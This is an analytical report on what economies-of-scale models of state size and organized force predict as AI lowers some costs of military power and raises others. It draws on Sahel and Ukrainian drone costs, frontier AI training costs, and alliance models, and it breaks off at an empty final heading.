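# What economies-of-scale models of force predict when AI makes military power cheap to scale

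## The question and the economics it rests on

Economists explain the size and number of states partly by the cost of armed force. They model force as a costly product, like steel or electricity, that a large producer may be able to make more cheaply per unit than a small one. From such assumptions they work out how far a state's borders can extend, how many rivals can coexist and how much a ruler can take from the ruled. AI is now changing these costs by doing work that people used to do in weapons, surveillance, cyber operations and command. This report calls all of these uses AI-enabled force. Few published papers apply the models to AI directly, so most predictions about it have to be deduced from theories developed with muskets, cannon or atomic bombs in mind.

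The deduction runs into a puzzle because two costs are moving in opposite directions. *African insurgents take war to the skies with off-the-shelf drones* (Corey-Boulet, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) describes rebels in Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger who have used drones costing a few hundred dollars to end the control of the air that governments there once had with jets and attack helicopters. In September 2023, an al Qaeda affiliate in Mali dropped two bombs from a small drone, and neither went off. By mid-November 2026, the same group had carried out 187 drone attacks. People still steer most drones of this type remotely, so the Sahel is an example of cheap force more than of AI-enabled force, but AI can replace the pilots.

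Frontier systems, meaning the most capable AI models of their time and the chips and data centres behind them, have instead become more expensive. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found in *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* that training costs had grown two- to threefold a year for eight years. Anthropic, one of the leading developers, spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in the whole of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. No militia can pay that, and few governments could. Drones therefore suggest a future in which small groups hold off states, rather than the one suggested by data centres, in which a handful of firms and states hold all the power that matters.

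The intuition behind both readings appears in George Orwell's *You and the Atom Bomb* (1945), which argued that despotism tends to follow when the leading weapon of an age is costly or hard to make, and that ordinary people have a chance when it is cheap and simple. Orwell thought tanks, battleships and bombers favoured tyrants, while rifles, muskets, longbows and hand grenades favoured the people. Almost any country could make a musket, and he thought the American and French revolutions depended on that. The breech-loading rifle was more complicated, but scores of countries made it and smugglers could carry it, so Boers, Bulgars and Moroccans could fight for independence and sometimes win. He thought the atomic bomb, like the battleship, would favour tyrants. Three or four countries at most could build one, and he expected two or three giant states to divide the world between them.

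Orwell offered this as a rule with exceptions, and he attached a condition that people who repeat it tend to leave out: a simple weapon helps the weak only "so long as there is no answer to it". His evidence is a few examples he picked himself. The rule fits later history badly in at least one respect, since the number of independent states multiplied in the decades after 1945 although the bomb stayed expensive. Orwell also wrote that only a way of fighting that did not need huge concentrations of industrial plant might reverse the drift towards giant states. This concerns the cost of getting started, which economists distinguish from the price of a single weapon.

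### Why "cheap" is not enough

The textbook treatment in CORE Econ's *The firm and its customers* uses a small car maker, but the algebra carries over to armies. The total cost of producing q units is

C(q) = F + cq

Here F is the fixed cost, which for armed force means what an actor must pay before it can field any force of a given kind, however little it fields. The marginal cost, c, is the cost of one more unit after that. Dividing the total by q gives the average cost per unit:

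C(q)/q = c + F/q

The second term shrinks as q grows because more units share the fixed cost. If F = 100 and c = 1, ten units cost 110 in all, or 11 each, while a thousand units cost 1,100, or 1.1 each. This fall in average cost as output rises is called economies of scale.

Minimum efficient scale is the smallest output at which average cost reaches its lowest level. In a second version of the car maker's accounts, CORE Econ lets marginal cost rise with output, as it might when machines break down and workers are paid overtime. Average cost is then lowest, at $11,000, when the firm makes 25 cars a day, so 25 cars is the minimum efficient scale. With the simple function F + cq, average cost keeps falling towards c without reaching it, so one has to choose a tolerance. If "efficient" means an average cost within a tenth of c, the producer must make 10F/c units, which is 1,000 in the example.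 Making that many costs F + 10F, or 11F, whatever c is. A lower marginal cost therefore does not reduce the budget an actor needs to produce efficiently, but a lower fixed cost does.

This is why we can conclude so little from the word "cheap". An actor with budget B can buy (B − F)/c units after paying the fixed cost F, where c is the marginal cost of a unit. The table shows this number for three invented budgets, with different fixed and marginal costs.

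| Costs | Units for a budget of 110 | Units for a budget of 1,100 | Units for a budget of 11,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| F = 100, c = 1 | 10 | 1,000 | 10,900 |
| F = 100, c = 0.1 | 100 | 10,000 | 109,000 |
| F = 10, c = 1 | 100 | 1,090 | 10,990 |
| F = 1,000, c = 0.1 | 0 | 1,000 | 100,000 |

With a fixed cost of F = 100 and a marginal cost of c = 1, the middle actor has ten times the small actor's budget but a hundred times its force, because the fixed cost uses up most of the small budget. Cutting the marginal cost to a tenth gives every actor ten times as many units and leaves the ratios between them unchanged. Cutting the fixed cost to a tenth instead narrows the gap between the small and middle actors from 100:1 to about 11:1, close to the ratio of their budgets.

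The bottom row is the one that resembles frontier AI, with a fixed cost ten times higher and a marginal cost ten times lower. The small actor cannot enter. The middle actor gets the same 1,000 units as at the start, so the whole revolution has done nothing for it, while the largest actor's arsenal has grown about ninefold. A journalist could truthfully report that force had become cheap in any of the three changed cases. (The small actor could of course go on buying the old kind of force and keep its ten units, and the comparison assumes that an old unit is worth as much as a new one, which is generous.)

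It also matters who pays the fixed cost. A film studio spends heavily on actors, crew and script before it has anything to show, and CORE Econ calls these "first copy costs"; further copies cost little. Training a frontier model is also a first-copy cost. But when a developer publishes an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, run and adapt, the people who download it skip that cost entirely. Drone buyers avoid the cost of developing drones in much the same way. Experts told Corey-Boulet and colleagues that insurgents in the Sahel bought commercial drones, had them smuggled into the desert and refitted them for war. A spokesman for Mali's separatists said Ukrainians had trained their drone pilots in a 30-day course, though Ukraine's foreign ministry denies supporting armed groups in the region. For these fighters, F was a month of lessons and a smuggling route, while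 for the manufacturer it was a factory and years of design work. The fighters still depend on someone continuing to sell them drones, just as buyers of the rifles that Orwell admired depended on someone selling rifles.

Orwell's condition that a weapon have no answer also matters. A drone worth a few hundred dollars can wreck an aircraft worth millions, but how good a bargain that is depends on what it costs to stop the drone. If a government can buy jammers or interceptors for even less, no one can tell from the drone's low price who will win.

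### The state as a producer of protection

Applying a car maker's cost curve to a government needs justification. The best-known defence is *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (Tilly, 1985), in which the sociologist Charles Tilly compared the builders of European states to racketeers, who sold safety from dangers partly of their own making to customers who could not refuse. To profit from selling protection, a ruler had to eliminate rival sellers in the same territory. The Tudors broke up the private retinues of England's great lords and razed their fortresses, and Richelieu began doing the same in France in the 1620s. A historian whom Tilly quotes lists the high cost of artillery among the reasons such campaigns succeeded across Europe.

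Tilly took the economics from Frederic Lane, a historian of Venice, and illustrates Lane's model with round figures. A prince spends 50 million pounds on enough force to keep out foreign enemies and control his subjects. He collects 75 million in taxes for the purpose, and the remaining 25 million is his "tribute", in effect a monopoly profit. To extend the example, if new technology cuts the cost of the force to 30 million and taxes stay the same, the tribute rises to 45 million and the subjects gain nothing. Whether they gain depends on who owns the government. Lane expected citizens who really controlled their state to push down both costs and tribute, a monarch to maximise tribute, and a junta to inflate costs through its own pay.

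Protection differs from most products because the seller can use it against competitors. A lord with more soldiers can drive out the lord next door, who therefore hires more soldiers too, and the subjects of both pay for them. Lane concluded that competition in violence generally raises costs, whereas competition in ordinary markets lowers them. In the model in *The Market for Protection and the Origin of the State* (2005), rival lords spend everything that collective protection saves on competing with one another, and the population can end up no better off than with no state at all, or worse off. This competition doesn't require open war. Harrison (2013) explains in *The Economics of Coercion and Conflict* that economists count costly investment in the means of coercion as conflict even when the threat alone is enough to settle the dispute, so states compete by force in peacetime too.

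If force has economies of scale, a single protector saves money. With F = 100 and c = 1, one protector supplies 1,000 units for 1,100, while two protectors supplying 500 each spend 1,200 in total, not counting anything they buy to use against each other. Lane (1958), in *Economic Consequences of Organized Violence*, thought the natural size of a monopoly's territory changed with the art of war. In much of medieval Europe, a government that tried to rule more than one province faced disadvantages of scale. By the seventeenth century, a government could hardly hold even a single province unless its army was strong enough to conquer a kingdom. The transitions between these sizes were periods of competition, when protection cost more. He added that in the atomic age there was perhaps no natural territory for a monopoly of force smaller than the whole world.

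That last remark is in a footnote and hedged with "perhaps", and nearly seventy years later there are still several nuclear powers. The evidence for the wider theory is thin too. Tilly said his own essay offered "few illustrations and no evidence worthy of the name", although he was drawing on long historical work on France. Quantity has also not always decided wars. Harrison points to Marathon, Cannae and Agincourt, where small armies destroyed much larger ones because the larger force lost cohesion. In his account, resources settled the two world wars only because the armies on both sides could suffer terrible defeats and hold together. Unlike the soldiers Harrison was writing about, machines do not panic, so scale may matter more for AI-enabled force than it did at Agincourt, but a shared software fault or a jammed radio link could stop a whole fleet at once.

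### Three families of models and three predictions

Economists model the size of states as a trade-off between the savings from shared defence and the discontent that comes with sharing a government. A larger state has more taxpayers to fund its army but also more people who want different things from it, a drawback called the heterogeneity cost. In *National Borders, Conflict and Peace*, Spolaore (2010) expects states to merge or grow when the savings rise relative to this cost and to break up when they fall relative to it.

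In contest models, rivals arm against each other. A contest success function converts their arsenals into each rival's chance of winning or share of the prize. The function's exponent, called decisiveness, sets how much an advantage in arms improves a rival's outcome.

Models of natural monopoly come from the study of water, gas and electricity supply, where one producer can often serve a market more cheaply than two or more could together. Lane applied them to force, where they imply that each territory tends towards a single protector and that new weapons can enlarge or shrink the territory.

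These models give three different predictions about AI, depending on which costs one thinks AI will change. One is hegemony, in which a single actor controls or can overrule all the others. Hegemony requires something like the cost structure in the bottom row of the table, where the fixed cost is so high that almost nobody can pay it, but each unit is then so cheap that whoever does pay can overwhelm the rest.

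A milder prediction is that incumbents get stronger without anyone taking over the world. An incumbent here is any actor that already holds power, whether a leading state or a government ruling its own population. For governments, the reasoning draws on Tilly's account of a shortage of officials and police. Before the French Revolution, no European ruler could afford enough of them to reach ordinary subjects directly, so kings governed through local magnates, who might one day lead a revolt. Software that watches and sorts people would ease that shortage.

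The hopeful reading of the drone war is that more small polities become viable. A small polity is a self-governing unit with few people and little money compared with its likely opponents. If the fixed cost falls, or if somebody else has already paid it, a small polity may be able to afford enough force to make attacking it a bad idea. The same reasoning applies to insurgents, whose success fewer people would welcome.

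These concern separate questions of how many powers there are, how firmly each one controls its own people, and how small a unit can be and still survive, so more than one can be right. Orwell combined them in one dark forecast. His giant states could not conquer one another, so there was no hegemon, but each controlled its own people tightly and small nations had no hope of surviving. Another combination is just as coherent. Cheap drones and open-weight models might protect dozens of small states from their neighbours while also strengthening each government's hold on its own citizens by making them easier to watch.

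Small polities can survive even under a hegemon if it chooses to protect them. Spolaore notes that some large countries already provide defence for smaller ones, as the United States does within NATO. A small state in that position can last a long time, but it depends on the larger country's money and willingness to defend it.

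## Which costs of armed force AI lowers and which it raises

The high fixed cost and tiny marginal cost in the bottom row of the previous section's table are a guess about AI. The guess's accuracy depends on what is being priced, because a drone, the pilot whom software might replace and the data centre used to train that software have little in common as economic goods. Some of their costs are also neither fixed nor marginal in the simple sense. These are recurring costs, which an actor has to pay again every few months or years, whatever the size of its force.

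| Layer | Kind of cost | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Training a frontier model | Fixed, and recurring with each new generation | Up |
| Chips and data centres | Fixed for an owner, marginal for a tenant | Up for a leading site, down per computation |
| Running a model | Marginal | Down for a given task, perhaps up for the best models |
| Drones and munitions | Marginal for the army that buys them | Low for small drones, but varies widely by class |
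| Operators | Marginal while each machine needs a person | Down if software takes over |
| Adapting to countermeasures | Recurring | Probably up |

### Training and data centres

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, shows that the computation used to train a frontier language model has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Since 2023, the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has risen about 49% a year, which makes computation about a third cheaper each year. Together, these trends imply that training costs should grow about 3.4-fold a year, close to Epoch's own figure of 3.5-fold. Frontier training is becoming more expensive only because developers buy so much more computation.

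A state that wanted a battleship in 1910 could ask a shipyard for the price. "Frontier" is a rank, so the fixed cost of having frontier AI is roughly whatever the other leaders are spending, and it rises when they spend more. The cost of reaching a particular level of ability falls instead, because Epoch AI expects efficiency gains to let smaller, cheaper models quickly match today's frontier models. Anyone applying a model of conflict to AI therefore has to decide whether an actor needs the best system or only a good one, because the fixed cost, F, rises in the first case and falls in the second.

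By July 2026 the most expensive known training run had cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4's in 2023, according to a chart of Epoch's data in Poleg's *The price of the frontier*. A medium-sized defence ministry could afford that, but the research that precedes the final run costs more. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, with only about a tenth going to the final runs for its released models. Most of the rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and basic research. Staff are also a large expense. Epoch AI's 2024 study of training costs put research staff at 29–49% of the cost of developing a model, and energy at only 2–6%.

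Armies pay for little of this directly. Anthropic took in $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and made an operating loss of $567 million, according to the stock-market filing described in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Its revenue covered nearly all its operating costs, whereas a battleship earns no revenue to offset its cost. For a state that is home to such a company, the fixed cost of military AI may be little more than the cost of getting the company to cooperate, by contract or by law. A state without one must pay the full cost. The arrangement depends on the company continuing to grow. The same filing lists $895.4 billion of computing commitments, about thirteen years of revenue at that quarter's rate, and *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that growth had slowed.

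Data centres are a recurring cost, though they look like a one-off purchase. Chips age quickly, so an owner who stopped spending after construction would have an outdated site within a few years. Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt site takes $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to operate. With the capital cost spread over the life of the equipment, the total including operation is $8.5 billion a year. It rises to about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts only three years and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven.

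AI data centers are growing fast. In November 2026 the largest by power was the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, at about 1,037 megawatts, followed by Colossus 2 in Memphis at 946, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch expects a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028. Epoch's capacity figures are estimates, and about a fifth of them are probably off by a factor of more than 1.4. In October 2026 Epoch found that the combined power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing about sixfold in 2023.

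A government that wants its own frontier AI system needs a willing chip supplier as well as a budget. One company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), and it makes most of them in Taiwan. The government therefore depends on TSMC or TSMC's customers to supply it.

### Running a model

After training, each further use of a model is a marginal cost. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level chosen. This range is so wide that a single figure for the fall in c is not very useful, but even a 9-fold annual fall is far faster than the fall in chip prices.

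Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for November 2026 also reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own, is growing 4.6-fold a year, while computing capacity is growing 2.6-fold. The price of using the best models may still not fall. Agents need a lot of memory to work through long documents and histories, and Epoch AI thinks a shortage of computing power is likely. It expects the shortage to raise the price of frontier models while ordinary users move to smaller ones. An army may therefore have to outbid banks and software companies for the best current model, even though it will pay less each year for older image-recognition models.

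### Drones and munitions

A first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small attack drone that a pilot steers through a video headset, cost about $400 in Ukraine in July 2026. *Ukraine Kills Russia’s $19M Mi-28 Helicopter With $400 FPV Drone* (Chiu, 2026) gives this price for a drone from one manufacturer, and Germany has financed 50,000 of that company's drones for Ukraine. An FPV drone usually flies only once, so its price is a marginal cost to the army that buys it.

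President Zelensky said in July that Ukraine was making 10 million drones a year and aiming for 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). Sceptics had questioned his first promise of one million. In late November, РБК-Україна's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів* (2026) put the year's output of FPV drones alone at 8–9 million. These are wartime figures from people with an interest in large numbers, but they roughly agree. If each of the 10 million drones cost $400, a year's production would cost $4 billion, less than half of what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in one quarter.

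The $400 figure applies to one class of weapon, not to drones that fly hundreds of kilometres or have to catch other aircraft. LB.ua's explainer *Як рахують вартість дрона* (2026) warns against comparing prices across classes. Even within a class, the airframe is the cheap part. Mukhina's *About $150 for airframe, about $875 for finished glider* (2026) reports that the Ukrainian maker BlueBird Tech sells a bare airframe for about $150 and the finished aircraft for about $875, so the added components and assembly account for more than four-fifths of the final price.

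*Cheap Is Not a Strategy* (2026), a Militarnyi blog post by Artem Veselov, objects that manufacturers and buyers keep asking how cheap a drone can be, when the cheapest drone rarely gives the cheapest result. In the terms used here, the marginal cost that matters, c, is the price of a drone divided by its chance of doing its job. With invented numbers, a $400 drone that succeeds one time in ten costs $4,000 per success, while an $800 drone that succeeds half the time costs $1,600. An AI guidance module could therefore make every drone more expensive but force cheaper. The enemy also affects c, since effective jamming raises the cost per success even if drone prices stay the same.

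### Soldiers and machines

Machines were replacing soldiers long before AI. Estimates for ten European countries show that the share of the population in the military rose for about nine centuries, peaked in the early twentieth century and has fallen since. Records for up to 146 countries between 1816 and 2007 show that this share also rises and then falls as income per head increases. Poor countries can spare few soldiers because most people have to grow food. As farming improves, armies grow. Eventually, wages rise so far relative to the price of equipment that governments start buying machines in place of soldiers. The share of the population in the military then falls, while spending on arms per soldier keeps rising.

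Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, written ε, which sets how strongly an army shifts from people to equipment when people become relatively more expensive. If w is a soldier's wage and p the price of a unit of equipment, then

equipment per soldier = constant × (w/p)^ε

The historical data imply an ε between 1.15 and 1.24. If soldiers become twice as expensive relative to equipment, an army ends up with about 2.2 to 2.4 times as much equipment per soldier. Any value above 1 means equipment also takes a growing share of spending as soldiers become relatively more expensive, and in the very long run the share of the population in the army tends to zero. The estimates are only slightly above 1, so the shift has been slow. Some of the measured shift may be an artefact, because the counts leave out civilian contractors who do work that soldiers once did.

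AI might change ε itself, which matters more than another fall in p. A human-piloted FPV drone and its pilot are complements, so cheaper drones are of limited use to an army that has run out of pilots. Suppose an attack takes a $400 drone and $600 worth of a crew's time. Both figures are invented, and the $600 includes the crew's training and the danger to them. Making the drone free would cut the cost of the attack by 40%. Replacing the crew with $100 of software would cut it by half. The number of crews would also no longer limit the number of attacks, so the army could grow as fast as its factories can.

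Military force depends less on population when machines replace soldiers as its main ingredient. A country with three times the people can field roughly three times as many soldiers, but the number of machines it can field depends on its budget B. A country of five million can therefore match one of fifteen million if its people are three times as rich and it taxes them at the same rate. Population still matters because people produce the income, but the change favours small rich states over large poor ones. The machines also need mechanics, programmers and factory workers, so some of the labour costs saved on soldiers reappear elsewhere in the budget.

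### Costs that come back

Armed force has always needed upkeep, but drones and software also lose value as the enemy learns to counter them. The enemy can jam a radio link, or change how its tanks look so that a program no longer recognises them. BlueBird's kit lets units choose their own control systems and cameras, which presumably makes it easier to replace a part that the enemy has learned to counter. Redesigning a system costs about the same whether it goes into a thousand drones or a million, so the cost of adaptation behaves like F, except that it recurs.

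If an actor has to pay F every T years, the formula from the previous section becomes (B − F/T)/c units a year, where B is the actor's annual budget. With the earlier invented values of F = 100 and c = 1, a small actor with a budget of 110 a year and a large one with 1,100 compare as follows.

| How long a design lasts | Small actor's units a year | Large actor's units a year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
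| 2 years | 60 | 1,050 | about 18:1 |
| 1 year | 10 | 1,000 | 100:1 |
| 6 months | 0 | 900 | no contest |

The small actor goes from a respectable force to none, while the large actor is barely affected. A fast race between measures and countermeasures therefore favours large actors even when every weapon is cheap. The small actor can avoid this disadvantage if someone else pays for the redesign, as an ally might by passing on each software update.

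AI coding tools should make each redesign cheaper, which lowers F. They also make the enemy's redesigns cheaper, so the enemy finds the next countermeasure sooner, which lowers T. If both halve, F/T is unchanged and neither side gains. It is hard to say which will fall faster, and the answer may differ between radio, where a fix can require new hardware, and software, where a fix can go out overnight.

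### Build, rent or download

An actor can get hold of an AI model in three ways, and the fixed costs differ by orders of magnitude.

Building a frontier AI system costs billions of dollars a year, but building one slightly behind the frontier costs far less. Denain and Wu calculate from company listing documents that the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai spent $141 million and $216 million on research computing in roughly the year to mid-2025. OpenAI spent $5 billion in 2024. A follower can skip experiments whose results the leader has already revealed, or train on the leader's outputs. Denain and Wu therefore expected followers to put a larger share of their computing into final training runs. MiniMax did, at about 23%, but Z.ai's share was 12%, close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to support a firm conclusion.

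Renting AI makes almost all of its cost marginal. The customer pays per token, a fragment of text a few letters long, and gets the best model on sale without owning a chip. Even companies that build models rent chips. SpaceXAI owns the chips in Colossus 2, with a capital cost of $35.8 billion, but Anthropic also uses them, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. However, a supplier can watch what its customers do, refuse a request or close an account. If a government rents its targeting from a foreign company, that company or the company's home government can switch off the force that depends on it.

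Downloading an open-weight model avoids this. The UK's AI Security Institute points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that providers cannot change or withdraw such a model once it is in use, and that anyone with a copy can remove its safeguards. The user needs chips to run it and people who can adapt it. Running it can also be much cheaper. At list prices, one long attempt at a simulated attack on a corporate network cost about $85 with Anthropic's closed models Opus 4.5 and 4.6, an estimated $46 with Z.ai's open GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with the open DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far than the others, but on shorter tasks that it and Opus 4.5 both solved every time, it cost $0.28 a task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50.

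Whether it is cheapest to build, download or rent a model depends on how much an actor plans to use it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that building has a fixed cost of F = 10,000 and a unit cost of c = 1, downloading has F = 10 and c = 2, and renting has F = 1 and c = 5. Renting is then cheapest up to three units of use, downloading from there to 9,990, and building above that. Nearly every army in the world would fall in the middle range. This calculation assumes the three options are equally good, but the downloadable model is usually some months older than the best model for rent.

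### Small models in cheap weapons

Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, argue that most of this attention to the frontier is misplaced. The mirage is the belief that an AI system is dangerous in proportion to the computing power used to train it. They say American policy adopted that belief because computing power is easy to measure. President Biden's 2023 order on AI set its threshold at models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and export rules restricted chips above set levels of performance, so neither covered small programs that do one military job well.

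Their best example comes from Ukraine, whose forces run models with only millions of parameters, about a thousandth the size of the smallest large language models. These models run on the Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer with about a fourteenth of the power of an H200 data-centre chip. They also describe *Zhousidun*, a dataset of Chinese origin for training a program to pick out radars and missile components on American and allied destroyers. For weapons like these, the fixed cost is mostly collecting and labelling the right pictures, which a country at war gets as a by-product of fighting. An actor can enter with a small F, and the marginal cost is a cheap chip per drone. If all AI-enabled force were of this kind, the high fixed cost in the bottom row of the table would be wrong.

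Two examples don't establish that, and the second shows an intention more than a working weapon. Gupta and Reddie also cite DeepSeek-R1 and Tencent's Hunyuan-Large, which Chinese companies trained on chips that complied with export rules. Both are large language models that needed a lot of computation, so they show that the chip controls didn't prevent such training, not that training compute is unimportant. Gupta and Reddie's proposed definition of weaponisation also covers systems that can generate "zero-day exploits", which are attacks on software flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about, and model size seems to matter a good deal for that task.

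AISI tested models on 70 short hacking problems and on longer simulated attacks, one of which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Closed models consistently did best. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on the short problems as the best closed models from four months earlier. In the 32-step attack, it matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled and finished level with a model almost seven months older. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for cyber operations at its release, but still well below the best closed American models. GLM-5.2 is a cheaper alternative, but it is still a large general model from a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on research. Nothing in *The LLM Mirage* suggests that a program with a few million parameters could do the same work.

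In cyber operations, then, training compute strongly affects when an ability first appears, but has much less effect on who has it a year later. A lead of several months can still be a large advantage, because whoever finds a flaw first can patch it at home and exploit it abroad. However, AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, so success against them may not carry over to a defended network. Polls by Epoch AI and Ipsos in June and September 2026 found no detectable rise in the share of US adults who had experienced a cyber incident, although a household survey would miss an intrusion into a military network.

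The best models may also matter for commanding large forces, though this rests on reasoning, with little measurement to support it. Ordinary optimisation software can divide a list of targets among a thousand drones. Guessing what an enemy commander intends, or rerouting an army's fuel after a bridge goes down, is closer to the open-ended work that people now give to frontier agents. If every vehicle or platoon had its own agent, the constraint would be how many agents could run at once. Epoch AI estimates that the memory shipped for AI chips through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million frontier agents at once, or billions of agents on efficient open models. Even 33 million agents would outnumber any army, so the world will have enough capacity, and an army's problem will be securing its share. Agents running in data centres would also have to reach the front by radio. A drone that loses this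 link can use only a model that fits on board, which is the kind Gupta and Reddie have in mind.

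## How the cost of defence shapes the size of states

*Conflict, Defense Spending and the Number of Nations* (Alesina and Spolaore, 2000) models the trade-off between the savings from shared defence and people's discontent at sharing a government. In the model, the world is a line with people spread evenly along it, and each country is a segment of the line with its government in the middle. The government costs the same whatever the segment's length, and people value it less the further they live from it. Distance represents differences in opinion as well as geography, so people at the border both live far from the capital and disagree with its government.

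The logic is easiest to follow in a simpler version where defence is the only thing the state provides. Suppose one person lives on each unit of the line, and the state needs one unit of force per person. F and c are the fixed and marginal costs of force, as before, and h is what a person loses for each unit of distance from the government. In a state of size s, people at the border live s/2 from the capital and the average person lives s/4 from it. The cost per person, counting discontent as a cost, is

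F/s + c + hs/4

The first term falls as the state grows and the last one rises. Their sum is lowest where the two are equal, which gives the best size:

s = 2√(F/h)

With h = 1 and F = 25, the best size is 10. Raising F to 100 doubles it to 20. The marginal cost c doesn't affect the best size, because protecting a person costs c whichever state they live in. Cheaper units of force therefore make everyone better off without giving anyone a reason to move a border. Alesina and Spolaore (1996), in *International Conflict, Defense Spending and the Size of Countries*, allow for a cost like c in a footnote and find that their results are qualitatively the same as long as part of the cost stays fixed.

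Applied to AI, this version predicts larger states, because frontier systems are raising F and the falling price of drones does not affect the result. The effect may be small, because size grows only with the square root of F, and F also includes the cost of courts, a currency and a tax office. If frontier AI made up a tenth of F, doubling its cost would raise the best size by only about 5%.

A state somewhat larger or smaller than the best size also costs each person only a little more, but the extra cost grows steeply when a state is far too small. When F = 100, the best size is 20, and each person pays 10 on top of c. In a state of 10 each person pays 12.5 on top of c, and in a state of 5, 21.25. In Alesina and Spolaore's model without conflict, majority votes produce states about 30% smaller than the size with the lowest average cost, because the voter who decides the result gains more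 from splitting a country than the average person does.

### What the force has to match

The marginal cost dropped out because the force grew in step with the population. That is reasonable for police or guards, but much military force has to match a threat instead. If a neighbour has a thousand missiles, a state needs enough interceptors for a thousand missiles whether it has one million people or ten. Let T be the number of units that the threat requires. The cost per person is then

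(F + cT)/s + hs/4

and the best size is

s = 2√((F + cT)/h)

The best size now depends on c. If F = 25, h = 1 and the bill for units, cT, is 75, the best size is 20. If cheaper weapons cut that bill to 25, the best size shrinks to about 14, but if the fixed cost also rises to 75, it returns to 20. Cheaper drones reduce the best size and more expensive data centres increase it, so in this example a forecast that considered only one of them would wrongly predict that states would break up or merge.

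T also depends on what the enemy can afford. Suppose the enemy has a budget B, pays the same prices, and spends everything on force. It gets (B − F)/c units. To match them one for one, the defending state must spend

F + c × (B − F)/c = B

Both costs cancel because halving the price of a drone lets the enemy buy twice as many, and the defender must then buy twice as many to keep up. The best size becomes 2√(B/h), which depends on how much the enemy spends but not on the technology. In this case, a cheap weapon makes small states more viable only if it helps the defender more than the attacker, or if the enemy spends its savings on something other than arms.

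The cost of AI-enabled force depends on different things for different tasks. The work of watching residents grows with their number, although software may do most of it. The number of interceptors a city needs depends on how many drones the enemy can send. Software that finds flaws in a country's computer networks is close to a pure fixed cost because the same repair works on every copy of a program, so it favours large states or groups of states that share repairs. Border surveillance falls in between. A compact country with four times the area has only about twice the border, so the cost per person falls with size, but more slowly than a fixed cost would. To predict how a weapon's price will affect the size of states, one also has to know what determines how many of that weapon a state needs.

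### Sharing defence without sharing a government

States can also share the cost of defence by treaty. Spolaore compares this with merging in a model of three equal populations, A, B and C, at the corners of a triangle. The land along each side produces output, and the two populations at its ends divide that land in proportion to their arms (a contest success function with decisiveness m = 1). They do not go to war, because both populations accept the border they would expect a war to produce. Weapons use up output that people could otherwise consume.

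Spolaore gives the results as fractions of R, the length of a side. Setting R = 36 turns them into whole numbers.

| Arrangement | Arms of A and B (each) | Arms of C | Consumption of A and B (each) | Consumption of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate states | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Non-aggression pact between A and B | 8 | 16 | 22 | 32 |
| Military alliance of A and B | 4 | 16 | 26 | 32 |
| Political union of A and B | 9 | 18 | 27 | 18 |

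As separate states, all three spend half their output on weapons and end up with the same land they would have had if none of them had armed. If all three disarmed, each could consume 36, but any one of them could then gain by arming.

A pact lets A and B stop arming against each other. Each cuts its arms from 18 units to 8, and C, now twice as strong as either, takes two-thirds of the land on each of its borders. A and B each lose 6 units of land but save 10 in weapons. In an alliance, they also use their arms jointly against C, so 4 units from each protect both allies as well as 8 from each did under the pact. Each ally still ignores the benefit its weapons bring to the other, so together they have only half as many arms as C. A union removes this free riding, so it buys 18 units of arms, matches C and recovers half of the disputed land.

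The alliance gives each member 8 of the 9 units it would gain from a union. Let H be what each population loses by living under a shared government. Merging is better than independence without an alliance if H is below 9, but better than the alliance only if H is below 1. These limits assume that A and B don't compete for control of the joint government. If they do, Spolaore finds that their efforts raise the loss by half, which lowers the limits to 6 and about 0.7. The choice between alliance and union makes a much larger difference to the outsider, C, which consumes 32 when its neighbours are allies and 18 when they merge. C therefore has good reason to tolerate the alliance and obstruct the union.

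This is a strong case for alliances as a substitute for size, but the model has no fixed cost; its savings come from using the same weapons on two borders. Suppose a frontier AI system costs F = 4 before it produces any force. A union pays this once, leaving each population with 25. Allies are left with 24 each if they build one system together and 22 each if they build separate ones. The union's lead over the alliance stays at 1 if the allies share a system but grows to 3 if they don't.

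A fixed cost also makes free riding more dangerous, because the allies may end up with no arms instead of too few. If C holds 16 units of arms, an ally that arms alone gains 12 units of land for 8 units of arms, so it would refuse to pay a fixed cost above 4. Together, the two allies gain 24 units of land from the same 8 units of arms, so they could pay a fixed cost of up to 16. If the cost is between 4 and 16, they need a binding agreement to share it.

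Allies can share a trained model more easily than most weapons because they can all use it at the same time, whereas a warship can only be in one place. But only an ally with its own copy can keep running the model after a quarrel.

### Conflict and the number of states

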